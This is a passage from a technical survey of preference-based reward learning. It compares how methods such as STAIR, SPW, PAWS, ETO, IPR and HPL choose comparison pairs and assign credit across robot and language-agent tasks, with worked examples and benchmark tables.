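But the robot doesn't need the list of 20. It never has to choose between a reach and a grasp, so it doesn't matter which ranks higher. The proof allows for this only partly, counting just $4!=24$ orders of the 20 actions as good enough. Any order will do if it ranks the five actions within each stage correctly, and there are $20!/(5!)^4$ of those, or about 11.7 billion. Counting all of them reduces the requirement from 61 answers to 28, the same as for four separate lists. This makes sense, because a learner that may compare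 across stages can also compare within them.

Most of the extra questions come from choosing pairs at random. Of the 190 possible pairs of 20 actions, only 40 (21%) come from the same stage. A second result assumes that the judge prefers some stages so strongly that this preference decides every comparison between actions from different stages. Those comparisons then give no information about which action to take, so getting 28 useful answers requires about 133 questions. When the number of stages $N$ is large, the useful share is roughly $1/N$, so doubling the number of stages doubles the questions needed with matched pairs but quadruples them with random pairs.

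Both results assume that the judge never makes mistakes, that the learner fits every answer, and that the learner can find the best policy only after ordering all the actions in each stage. The last assumption is pessimistic, since finding the best of five actions takes four comparisons, or 16 for four stages. These are counts of labels, separate from the bounds on learning regret that depend on the number of segments. In a simulated chain of 100 stages with five actions each, the learner did better with pairs from the same stage than with random pairs, only about 1% of which come from the same stage.

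Perhaps the most important assumption is that the reward model is a table with a separate entry for each action in each stage. Unlike a neural network, such a model can't apply what it learns about one entry to another. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trained reward models for language models on 40,000 comparisons, either between two answers to the same prompt or between answers to different prompts. They then used each reward model to pick the best of many answers to a single prompt. Comparisons across prompts should have wasted labels by the sorting argument, much as comparisons across stages do, but they produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt.

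Sun and colleagues explain this by noting that two answers to one prompt are often about equally good, and judges make more mistakes on close pairs. Mixing prompts helped most when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality, and made little difference when they were the best and worst of ten. The experiment shows that mixed comparisons can teach a network something about choices within a group. It doesn't show that people can compare answers to unrelated questions, because the judge was another reward model with simulated errors. Mixed comparisons probably work better for text, where much of what makes an answer helpful applies to many prompts, than for a robot whose reach and grasp have less in common.

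### Using time to find the stages

STARE needs hand-written rules to detect each stage. *STAIR* instead estimates how easily the current policy gets from one state to another, and treats states that are close in this sense as belonging to the same stage. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the policy, having started in state $x$, is in state $y$ at a random later moment, with nearer moments more likely. The *temporal distance* is

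$$d(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid y)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

If the policy always gets from $x$ to $y$ in $k$ steps and visits $y$ only once, the distance is $k\log(1/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, ten steps give a distance of 0.10. If only half the attempts reach $y$, the distance grows by $\log 2=0.69$, as much as 69 more steps would add. Two states can therefore be far apart because the policy takes many steps to get from one to the other or because it rarely gets there.

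A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the program can't simply count visits. It uses *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Each real pair $(x_i,y_i)$ consists of an earlier and a later state from one attempt. For a batch of $B$ pairs, training adjusts the network's score $f$ to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}+\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_j,y_i)}}\right].$$

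The first fraction is the probability of picking the right later state for $x_i$ from the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right earlier state for $y_i$. The best possible score is $\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$ plus a constant, where $p(y)$ measures how common $y$ is overall. Taking the difference $d(x,y)=f(y,y)-f(x,y)$ removes both $p(y)$ and the constant. After each update, the program discards the recordings it used, so the next update reflects the newer policy.

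To compare two segments, the program averages four distances between their endpoints. If segment $A$ runs from $a$ to $a'$ and segment $B$ from $b$ to $b'$,

$$D(A,B)=\tfrac14\big[d(a,b)+d(a',b')+d(a,b')+d(a',b)\big].$$

The first two terms are small if the two segments begin in similar situations and end in similar situations. The other two are small only if the situation also changes little within each segment. Two segments that both stay near the handle therefore get a smaller distance than two that both go from the reach into the sliding.

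Temporal distance only roughly indicates whether two states belong to the same stage. The last state of the reach and the first state of the grasp are in different stages but one step apart, while the two ends of a long carry are in the same stage but may be 50 steps apart. Luan and colleagues prove that the bounds on $D$ rise as the segments become less well matched, but their proof assumes a minimum distance between any two states in different stages. In a continuous movement, that minimum could be a single step. Temporal distance also depends on direction, since the arm moves easily from reaching to sliding but may never go back. All four distances run from $A$ to $B$, so the same two segments can look close or far apart depending on which one is $A$.

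The program then scores a large number of candidate pairs and sends those with the highest scores to the judge. With the settings in the main experiments, the score is

$$I(A,B)=(2-D)(0.1+U).$$

Here $U$ measures how much three reward models, trained from different random starting points, disagree about which segment is better. The program rescales $D$ and $U$ to lie between 0 and 1. A better stage match can at most double a pair's score, whereas more disagreement can multiply it by up to 11. For example, a badly matched pair with maximum disagreement scores 1.1, and a perfectly matched pair with no disagreement scores 0.2. So STAIR favours matched pairs but can still choose badly matched ones. Replacing the 2 with a 1, which gives the worst-matched pairs a score of zero, made little difference. Success fell from 100% to 99.9% at opening a door and from 91% to 88% at sweeping a block into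 a hole.

*SENIOR* (2025) instead selects segments with plenty of movement in distinct directions. It warns that selecting by uncertainty can pick segments in which the robot hardly moves, which teach little and are easily mislabelled, and that very similar movements are hard to compare. STAIR could also pick segments with little movement, because its distance favours segments that cover little ground. But two segments from the same stage can still be clearly different, such as two ways of approaching the same handle.

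### Results with a scripted judge

In the benchmarks, a program labelled every pair by comparing the summed task reward of the two segments. Unlike a person, the program can compare a reach with a grasp without difficulty, so these experiments can't show whether people find matched pairs easier to judge.

Luan and colleagues compared STAIR with five other preference-learning methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, including opening doors and windows, turning on a tap and pushing a button. STAIR did best on all seven and reached almost 100% success on most. The most detailed results are for opening a door, where they varied the number of questions and compared STAIR with PEBBLE, which selects pairs by disagreement alone.

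| Questions | STAIR, success (%) | PEBBLE, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.0 ± 23.2 | 20.0 ± 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 77.8 ± 11.7 | 28.8 ± 17.0 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 85.6 ± 12.8 |
| 10,000 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 92.5 ± 6.5 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, followed by the standard deviation. STAIR's 32-point lead at 500 questions is uncertain because the runs varied so much, but its 49-point lead at 2,000 questions is clear. STAIR also did better with 5,000 questions than PEBBLE did with 10,000.

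STAIR also helped with walking and running, although these tasks have no obvious stages. On three such tasks, it beat PEBBLE and was competitive with the other methods. Luan and colleagues suggest that selection by temporal distance creates a curriculum. Early in training, a four-legged robot falls often, so the states before and after a fall are close together, and the program selects pairs that teach the robot to stay upright. Once falls become rare, those states move apart, and the program selects pairs that compare different ways of walking. No experiment isolates this effect. But if the explanation is right, some of the gain on the manipulation tasks may also come from asking people about the policy's current behaviour rather than from matching stages.

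The ablations fit either explanation. STAIR did worse when it updated the temporal distance less often, and when it used the number of steps since the start of the attempt as a substitute for the stage. The same step number can fall in different stages in old and new recordings, since an early policy may still be reaching at step 60, when a later one has already opened the door. A third version, which measured each state's temporal distance from the start of the attempt, also did worse.

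Wrong labels hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others. With a judge who erred at random 10% of the time, STAIR still opened the door in 99.9% of attempts, but its success at sweeping the block into the hole fell from 91% to 49%. PEBBLE's success rate there was only 30%. These errors were equally likely for matched and mixed pairs, so a judge who makes more mistakes when the stages differ would better test the psychological argument.

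In a further test, Luan and colleagues again acted as the labellers, watching pairs of two-second clips and saying whether both showed the same stage. They gave 50 answers per task without knowing which method had selected each pair. They judged more of STAIR's pairs than PEBBLE's to be from the same stage, so by their judgement the temporal distance finds matched pairs more often than a method that ignores stages. But they weren't choosing the better clip in this test, and no robot in the paper learned from human preferences.

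### What same-stage comparisons leave out

We can't tell from comparisons within a stage how much the stage itself is worth. Same-stage comparisons can't determine a separate constant for each stage, just as comparisons of equally long clips can't determine a constant added to every step's reward. In the simplified chain, these constants don't change which policy is best, because every attempt spends one step in each stage and so gets the same total from them.

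A real arm can also affect how long a stage lasts. If the model gives each step of the reach too much reward, the arm may hover near the handle to collect it and never open the window. A fixed order of stages therefore doesn't make the constants harmless if the time spent in each stage can vary.

The problem is more obvious when the robot can choose which stage to enter. Suppose it can move a cup by carrying it or by sliding it across the table, which takes the same time but scratches the surface.

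| Movement | True reward | Reward the model might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Careful carry | 5 | 1 |
| Clumsy carry | 3 | −1 |
| Careful slide | 2 | 4 |
| Clumsy slide | 0 | 2 |

Under both sets of rewards, the judge has an 88% chance of preferring the careful version of each movement. Same-stage comparisons therefore can't distinguish the two sets, even though carrying the cup scores higher than sliding it under the true rewards and lower under the learned ones. Comparing a careful carry with a careful slide would help distinguish them, because the judge should prefer the carry 95% of the time under the true rewards and 5% under the learned ones.

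The identifiability theorem of Skalse and colleagues doesn't rule out this failure, because it allows comparisons between any two fragments. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when some comparisons aren't allowed. Comparing clips from different stages doesn't always solve the problem either, if all the clips have the same length. Knox and colleagues constructed two small tasks that have different best first moves but produce the same error-free preferences, based on summed reward, for every pair of one-step clips.

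People's preference for later segments may therefore be useful. Luan and colleagues treat it as a source of uninformative labels, but the robot can also learn from it that sliding the window open is better than waiting beside the handle. STAIR keeps some of this information because it doesn't exclude pairs from different stages, which may help explain why its robots finish their tasks. A learner might not need many of these pairs. With four stages of five actions each, same-stage comparisons have to determine 16 differences in reward between actions, which leaves only three differences between stages for the other pairs to determine.

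## PAWS and SPW: one label, two ways to spread it over the actions

STAIR improves the questions that go to the judge. PAWS (preference learning with advantage-weighted segments) and SPW (search-based preference weighting) instead change how the program uses the answers. Both use ordinary questions, in which a judge compares two randomly chosen segments and gives one label. SPW divides the credit unevenly among the steps of a segment, while PAWS doesn't divide it. Both learn from a fixed set of recordings, without further practice by the robot.

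### Why learned rewards come out flat

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced SPW in August 2025, plots the reward a standard model gives each step as a robot arm closes a box. The learned reward is almost a straight line, although the true reward has clear peaks. In a second task, unplugging a peg, more than 40% of the steps have a true reward below 0.05, but the model rates most steps at about 0.4 to 0.5.

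The paper blames the Bradley–Terry loss, which it says stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one scores higher. In fact the push only weakens, from 0.50 when the scores are equal to 0.05 when the preferred segment leads by 3. But a long segment can build up that lead from tiny differences, such as an extra 0.06 per step over 50 steps. The loss also pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred segment equally, so peaks can appear only if other comparisons treat some of those steps differently.

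Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found the same bunching in the middle on two tasks with a simulated walking robot. They trained a policy that could pursue many goals, then specified the goal using either the true rewards or rewards learned from comparisons. The robot performed substantially worse with the learned rewards. The pretrained policy was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the rewards.

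### SPW: more weight for steps that resemble an expert's

SPW needs at least one recording of an expert doing the task. For each step in a labelled segment, the program searches that recording for the most similar combination of state and action, and notes the distance $d_t$ between the two. It then turns the distances within the segment into weights that add up to one:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\kappa}}.$$

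A small $\kappa$ concentrates the weight on the steps closest to the expert's, and a very large $\kappa$ makes all the weights equal. A segment's score becomes $\sum_t w_t\,r(s_t,a_t)$ instead of the plain sum, and the rest of the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same. After training, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the reward model without the weights.

Suppose a robot wanders for 40 steps and then grips a lid properly for 10, and the judge prefers this to a segment of only wandering. With equal weights, the gripping gets 20% of the credit. With weights based on distance from the expert's steps, it gets 77% if the distance is 2 for the wandering steps and 0.2 for the gripping steps, and $\kappa$ is 0.7. The reward for gripping then rises much faster than the reward for wandering.

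The weights work less well for the attempt that tipped the cup. With the same distances, its four sound steps get about 24.5% of the weight each and the tipping gets 1.9%. The judge rejected the attempt because of the tipping, but the update barely lowers the reward for tipping and lowers the reward for the sound steps more. The successful attempt, whose five steps each get 20% of the weight, offsets most of this by raising the reward for the same sound steps. It also raises the reward for a proper placing, so the model still learns something about the placing. But equal weights would have lowered the reward for tipping about ten times as much.

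This happens because the weights measure resemblance to an expert, and the label alone determines whether a step's reward goes up or down. If a losing segment has one expert-like moment, most of the reduction in reward falls on that moment. In effect, SPW compares the most expert-like parts of the two segments. It also gives little weight to a good method that the expert didn't use.

### What one demonstration adds

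The main experiment covered eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. The recordings were made while other learning programs practised, so they contained a lot of unskilled behaviour. Every preference-learning method used computed labels. Except for IPL, which trains a policy without a separate reward model, the methods differed mainly in how they learned the reward. The table gives averages over the eight tasks for four of the methods. LiRE learns from ranked lists of segments, and D-REX adds artificial pairs in which the expert beats an ordinary recording.

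| Method | Uses a demonstration | Success with 100 labels (%) | Success with 200 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | No | 45.2 | 42.5 |
| LiRE | No | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| D-REX | Yes | 47.2 | 44.9 |
| SPW | Yes | 62.1 | 68.7 |

D-REX is the fairest comparison because it also had the demonstration. SPW's lead over the standard model varied greatly by task. With 100 labels, SPW raised success at closing the box from 1.6% to 46.8%, but the standard model already reached 98.0% at pulling a lever, which left little room for improvement. LiRE did better than SPW at pulling a handle. Results for a single task often varied by 10 to 15 points between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

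Making the weights equal clearly lowered success, which supports the idea that the weighting causes the improvement. The learned rewards also looked more like the true ones. For the peg task, the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, fell from 4.46 to 0.48. It compares only how often each reward value occurs, so the values could match while belonging to the wrong steps. The reward curves for individual segments are better evidence, but the paper shows them for only two tasks.

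With 200 labels from experienced human annotators, SPW closed the box in 56.4% of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 70.0%, compared with 2.0% and 40.4% for D-REX. The paper suggests that people's preferences depend on a few key moments, which SPW can pick out. But if the key moment is a mistake, the weights tend to hide it.

### PAWS: use only the total

In the PAWS paper (ICML 2026), Taranovic and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between training and the policy update. Training tests only the model's total for a segment, which is 64 steps long in their main experiments, but the policy update uses the model's values for single steps.

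They call this mismatch a distribution shift. The term fits a *transformer* most literally, because a transformer processes the whole segment at once, so a single step is a kind of input it wasn't trained on. A simpler network that always receives one step at a time gets the same kind of input in both phases, so its only problem is that many sets of step values fit the same labels.

PAWS trains its model with the usual loss, but treats the values as advantages instead of rewards. For a segment $\xi$, the segment-level advantage is

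$$A(\xi)=\sum_{t\in\xi}A(s_t,a_t),$$

and the probability of preferring one segment to another is a sigmoid of the difference in their advantages. Renaming the quantity doesn't change the formula. As *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains, the same loss recovers rewards if people judge by summed reward, and advantages if they judge by regret.

The program then looks for a new distribution $p$ over the recorded segments that has a high average advantage but stays close to the original distribution $p_D$:

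$$\max_p\ \sum_\xi p(\xi)A(\xi)\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_D)\le\epsilon.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ matters because the robot can't try out new behaviour to check whether the model is right. The solution multiplies the original frequency of each segment by an exponential weight, $p^*(\xi)\propto p_D(\xi)\,e^{A(\xi)/\lambda}$, where a tighter limit means a larger $\lambda$ and more even weights. Finally, the policy imitates the reweighted segments by minimising

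$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\xi}e^{A(\xi)/\lambda}\sum_{t\in\xi}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, as GRAPE's loss does. But GRAPE lowers the probability of every action in the losing attempt. The weights in PAWS are always positive, so the policy still imitates a poor segment, but with less influence from it.

The three explanations for the tipped cup all gave the successful attempt a total of 5 and the failed one a total of 2. With $\lambda=1$, PAWS therefore gives the successful attempt $e^3\approx20$ times the weight of the failed one, whichever explanation the model has learned. If the program instead used the values of single steps, and the model had wrongly attributed the failure to the grasp, the policy would imitate the tipping as strongly as the proper placing and largely ignore a sound grasp. If the model had correctly attributed the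 failure to the placing, single-step weights would be better than PAWS, because they would keep the four sound steps at full strength and discard only the tipping. PAWS gives up that possible gain to avoid the damage from a wrong attribution.

Choosing $\lambda$ by hand is difficult, so the program works backwards from how many segments should influence the update. If segment $i$ has a share $v_i$ of the total weight, this effective number is

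$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

Four segments with advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1 count as about 2.1 segments if $\lambda=1$ and 1.3 if $\lambda=0.5$. For the robot-arm tasks, Taranovic and colleagues set the effective number of segments to 10% of the data. Using 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but with 50, a larger share was better because 10% left too little to learn from.

### Isolating the size of the update

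Taranovic and colleagues tested whether updating on whole segments matters by training the same kinds of model on the same computed labels, then updating the policy with either segment-level or step-level advantages. These are the average success rates over ten Meta-World tasks for both versions and two of the other methods they tested.

| Method | 50 comparisons (%) | 500 comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|
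| Segment-level update, simple network | 51 | 78 |
| Segment-level update, transformer | 52 | 78 |
| Step-level update, simple network | 40 | 67 |
| Step-level update, transformer | 44 | 63 |
| Plain imitation | 46 | 57 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 | 74 |

With 500 comparisons, segment-level updates beat step-level updates by 11 points for the simple network and 15 for the transformer. With 50 comparisons, step-level updates did worse than plain imitation, so the step values probably did more harm than good.

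The last row suggests that querying a model at single steps doesn't always hurt performance so much. Preference Transformer, an earlier method, also does this, by Taranovic and colleagues' own account. It came within 5 points of PAWS with 500 comparisons and within 2 with 50. Unlike the step-level version of PAWS, it learns how much reward will follow from each state, which may smooth out some errors in the rewards of single steps.

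In another test, the researchers changed only the length of the pieces used in the policy update. They trained the transformer on comparisons of 64-step segments, then cut the recordings into shorter pieces for the update.

| Steps in each update segment | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 78.2 | 75.8 | 69.9 | 64.3 |

Halving the length from 64 to 32 steps lowered performance only slightly, so the update segments don't have to be exactly as long as the labelled ones. But at 8 steps, performance was almost as low as the 63% for single steps, so the model's totals seem to become unreliable well before segments shrink to a single step.

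Short comparisons can still be useful for learning. When the researchers also varied the segment length, step-level updates worked best with one-step segments, where they are identical to segment-level updates. Their success fell sharply as the segments grew to about 16 steps, while segment-level updates stayed much steadier. However, a program judged the comparisons, and the researchers used more labels for shorter segments to keep the total amount of behaviour roughly constant. They used 10,000 pairs at 64 steps and 20,000 at 32. On that pattern, one-step segments would need 640,000 pairs, and people would have very little context for judging them.

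Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analysed this trade-off for a method that also gives a whole segment one weight, but has no reward model. They assume that people judge a segment by the reward in it plus a guess about what the current policy will earn afterwards. If the judge can watch $N$ steps in total, divided into segments of length $L$, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

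$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2}}_{\text{too few comparisons}}+\underbrace{\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}}_{\text{the judge's guess}}.$$

The first term grows with $L$ because longer segments mean fewer comparisons. The second shrinks because the judge's guess, which can be wrong by up to $\nu$, concerns rewards further in the future. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, lengthening segments from 5 to 40 steps multiplies the first term by 2.8 and cuts the second by about 30%. A larger budget reduces only the first term, so it favours longer segments. In a test with a simulated running robot and computed labels, the best length rose with the budget.

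### A weak correlation and a small human test

Taranovic and colleagues also used rank correlation to measure how closely the trained policies agreed with an expert policy about which actions in a segment were more likely. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.22 after segment-level updates and 0.05 after step-level updates.

Even 0.22 is a weak correlation, and the results varied widely between tasks. After segment-level updates, the correlation was 0.57 for closing a tap but −0.26 for pulling a lever, where step-level updates gave a higher value, −0.10. For sweeping an object into a hole, it was 0.00 after segment-level updates, although PAWS succeeded in 74% of attempts. So the policy can do well without reproducing the expert's order of actions, and the correlation is weak evidence of whether PAWS has found the step that went wrong.

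In a test with human judges, ten non-authors each compared 50 pairs of segments for two tasks, pressing a button and opening a door, and had to choose one segment from each pair. The researchers trained a separate policy on each person's answers, so the averages reflect differences between people as well as between training runs.

| Success with human labels (%) | Pressing a button | Opening a door |
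|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 44.7 | 73.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| PAWS, transformer | 57.2 | 82.2 |
| PAWS, simple network | 56.2 | 86.0 |

On the button-pressing task, PAWS's lead over Preference Transformer is too small to be convincing. On the door-opening task, the simple version of PAWS was clearly better than most of the other methods, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, but its lead over Preference Transformer held only under a less strict correction. The human test didn't include a step-level version of PAWS, so it doesn't isolate the effect of segment-level updates.

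### Good throughout, bad throughout, or mixed

The recordings for all these tests came from four policies saved at different points in an expert's training. On the door-opening task, they succeeded in 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of attempts. A segment from the weakest policy is likely to be poor throughout, and one from the strongest good throughout. Giving every action the same weight works well here because a segment's quality is a good guide to the quality of each action.

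A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose the quality of a step is the sum of the skill of the policy that produced it and an independent variation at each step. If skill accounts for a share $\rho$ of the differences in quality between steps, then the average over a segment of $N$ steps accounts for

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}.$$

For 64 steps, this is about 90% if $\rho=0.9$, but only 1.6% if $\rho=0$. In the second case, even a perfect judge of segments would provide almost no information about which actions to imitate.

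Taranovic and colleagues say their mixture is more realistic than data made by adding random noise to individual actions, since human operators also differ in skill. They cite the experiments in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which added such noise to recordings from policies that succeeded in roughly 16% to 60% of attempts, depending on the task. They expect single-step weights to do better than PAWS on data with independent noise, but they didn't test this.

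They also concede that PAWS is less effective when a segment mixes good and bad actions. The tipped cup is an example, with three good stages and one bad one. With plenty of faultless attempts, PAWS can give the failed one a low weight and lose only some useful examples of grasping and carrying. The problem is worse if every attempt has a fault. Suppose half the recordings show a good grasp and a bad placing, and the other half show the reverse. A good stage has an advantage of 1, a bad one has −1, and $\lambda$ is 1.

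| Weights | Good grasp imitated (%) | Good placing imitated (%) | Both good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per attempt | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Correct weight for each stage | 88 | 88 | 78 |
| Stage weights with good and bad swapped | 12 | 12 | 1 |

Both kinds of attempt have a total advantage of zero, so PAWS imitates the good and bad versions equally. Correct stage weights would combine the good grasp from one half with the good placing from the other. PAWS avoids the risk shown in the last row.

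PAWS therefore suits recordings from operators of clearly different skill, while SPW suits long segments with a few useful moments that also occur in an expert's demonstration. Neither suits an otherwise sound attempt with a single mistake, because PAWS spreads the blame over the whole segment and SPW assigns very little of it to the mistake. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same recordings.

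PAWS could still handle such a mistake if each segment covered exactly one stage and the judge compared segments of the same stage. The shared weight would then apply only to the placing, similar to how STARE treats each stage separately. Cutting the recordings into stages only for the update might not be enough, since success fell when the update segments were much shorter than the ones the judge had compared. Taranovic and colleagues instead propose that the program learn to adjust the weights within a segment.

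## Hierarchical preference learning: three sizes of comparison in language-model agents

Two recordings of a robot rarely pass through exactly the same state, so a comparison of one stage often starts from unequal positions. Language-model agents that act in a text simulation avoid this problem because a program can restart the simulation, replay the agent's actions up to any point in a task and let the agent continue from there. The program can therefore compare two continuations that start from the same state.

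In each step, the agent receives a description of its surroundings, writes a line of reasoning and issues a command. In ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, one task is to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The agent has to find a mug, cool it in the fridge and carry it to the cabinet within 30 steps, and the simulator returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In WebShop, the agent searches a site with over a million products and buys one, and the score depends on how well the product matches the request. In InterCode-SQL, it answers questions by querying a database, and the score measures the overlap with the correct records. All the preferences below are computed labels based on these final scores, with no human comparisons of behaviour.

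### Whole attempts: ETO

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model to imitate good demonstrations, then had it attempt each training task once. If its score differed from the demonstration's, they paired the two for the DPO loss, with the higher-scoring one preferred. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score rose from 63.1 to 67.4 on WebShop and from 67.2 to 72.4 on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks.

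As in GRAPE, the loss makes every action in the losing attempt less likely, including a sensible search for the mug. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the agent as if it had gone wrong from the first action.

They also tested comparisons of single actions. The program replayed a demonstration up to some step, let the agent take over, and compared the agent's next action with the demonstration's. The final score of that one continuation determined the label. With the same training settings, the WebShop score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, slightly below imitation alone, and a mixture of both kinds of pair reached 64.3. Song and colleagues suspect that the labels were inaccurate. A good action gets a bad label if the agent makes a mistake five turns later. GRAPE's single-step baseline for robots also did worse than whole-trajectory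 training, but the source of its labels is unknown.

### Continuations from each step: IPR

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, tried to improve the labels by finishing the task several times. Their method, IPR, also branches off from a demonstration. After the demonstration's action and again after the agent's, the imitation-trained model completes the task $N=5$ times, and the average score becomes the value of that action:

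$$\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\tau^{(i)}).$$

IPR keeps the pair if the value of the agent's action falls below that of the demonstration's action by more than a threshold and the agent's attempt also ended with a lower score. The DPO loss then compares the two continuations from that step to the end of the task.

In IPR, the comparison starts at a single step, but the update covers every action from there on. If a 12-step demonstration yields a pair at every step, its last action appears in 12 of the preferred continuations and its first action in only one. IPR identifies the step where two attempts diverge, but it still spreads the blame for the worse outcome over all the later actions.

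IPR trains on these pairs together with ETO's whole-trajectory pairs and an imitation loss. It averaged 69.4 across the three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for ETO. Xiong and colleagues also removed each part of the loss in turn.

| Training loss | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without whole-trajectory pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
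| Without pairs from each step | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without imitation | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

The pairs from each step mattered more than the whole-trajectory pairs, but imitation mattered most. DPO controls only how likely the preferred behaviour is relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely. Xiong and colleagues argue that this is especially harmful when few of the possible actions are correct.

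### How noisy are five completions?

If the model succeeds with probability $p$ after an action, a success rate estimated from $n$ completions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p=0.5$ and $n=5$, the standard error is 0.22, which is larger than the effect of many single actions on the chance of success.

Suppose the agent would succeed half the time if it wandered around the kitchen. Going to the fridge might raise this only to 60%, because the agent may still forget to cool the mug. Once the mug is cool, the chance might be 80%. The table gives the probability that the better behaviour succeeds more often when each is followed by five completions.

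| Comparison with wandering | True success rates | Better one ahead | Tie | Worse one ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After going to the fridge | 60% and 50% | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| After cooling the mug | 80% and 50% | 76% | 16% | 8% |

The main statistical argument for comparing several actions at once is that their combined effect can be large enough to detect. Grouping actions also leaves fewer values to estimate, so each estimate can use more completions. Five completions for each of 12 steps make 60 in total. Dividing the same 60 among four groups of three steps would give each group 15 and reduce the largest standard error from 0.22 to 0.13.

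IPR always labels the demonstration as better, so noise can't reverse a label, but it can let through pairs in which the agent did nothing wrong. With the threshold of 0.5 that Xiong and colleagues used for ALFWorld, two equally good actions, each with a 50% chance of success, would pass the value test about 5% of the time. For WebShop they set the threshold at 0.01, so almost any chance difference in the demonstration's favour was enough to pass. In a separate check with a threshold of 0.35, up to 82% of the WebShop pairs agreed with a hand-written scoring of the pages.

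### Action groups

In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) added a third kind of comparison, intermediate in size between whole attempts and continuations. Their method, hierarchical preference learning (HPL), divides each demonstration into *action groups*, runs of consecutive actions that ideally carry out one sub-task. GPT-4o produced the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only those with high scores. They tested four ways of dividing the demonstrations into groups.

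| Method | Where a new group begins |
|---|---|
| Fixed number | After each third of the demonstration |
| Fixed size | After every three actions |
| Uncertainty | Where the policy is unusually unsure what to do next (the top 20% of steps) |
| Language model | Where GPT-4o identifies a new sub-task |

The last method comes closest to finding stages, while the first two can split a sub-task. The uncertainty method assumes that the policy is most uncertain when it has finished one sub-task and must choose the next.

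For each group, the imitation-trained model starts from the same history and generates a competing group with the same number of actions. The group loss is the usual DPO loss, with the two groups in place of the two responses and their shared history in place of the prompt.

HPL adds the group loss to the imitation loss, the whole-trajectory loss and IPR's loss. Of the three preference losses, only the group loss stops before the end of the task, so a later mistake can't affect the update for the current group.

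Using segments of equal length can cause wrong labels. Suppose the demonstration cools the mug in two actions, while the agent checks the sink, goes to the fridge, and would cool the mug on its third action. The agent's segment is cut after two actions, so the loss makes going to the fridge less likely, even though that step was useful. *SDPO* (2025), which compares segments of social conversations, also keeps them equal in length, because this removes a normalising term from its loss. The paper acknowledges that the losing segment may contain harmless turns or miss some of the errors. The method still significantly outperformed ETO on SOTOPIA, a benchmark for social dialogue.

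HPL estimates a group's value by completing the task five times from the state where the group ends. In Gao and colleagues' example, the agent washes an apple before putting it in the fridge. If two of three completions from that point succeed, the washing has a value of 0.67. HPL uses the values to help filter the pairs and decide when each enters training, but they don't appear in the loss.

HPL uses five completions per group, so its values have the same standard error as IPR's when the chance of success is the same. Any gain in reliability must come from larger differences between the groups. The published abstracts object to step-level comparisons for two different reasons. One calls them too "myopic" to capture the value of several actions together, while the conference version by Gao and colleagues says they are noisy when completions are limited. The second objection fits IPR better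 because IPR's comparisons run to the end of the task.

Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that groups reduce variance while adding little bias, but it tells us little about these tasks. For groups of $k$ actions, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a largest reward $R_{\max}$, it limits the added bias to

$$\frac{2\beta R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^k.$$

With $\beta=0.3$ (the value used in the experiments), $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this limit falls below 0.1 only when groups contain at least 637 actions, but an ALFWorld attempt lasts at most 30 turns. The claimed reduction in variance relative to step-level training doesn't follow from the proof either. In the proof's formulas, both variances are inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations times their length, so longer tasks don't increase any advantage groups have.

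### Short, clear pairs first

HPL sorts the group pairs by length and by the difference in estimated value. On ALFWorld, short groups have up to three actions and long ones more than six. A pair counts as clear if the difference is above roughly 0.7 and close if it is below roughly 0.4.

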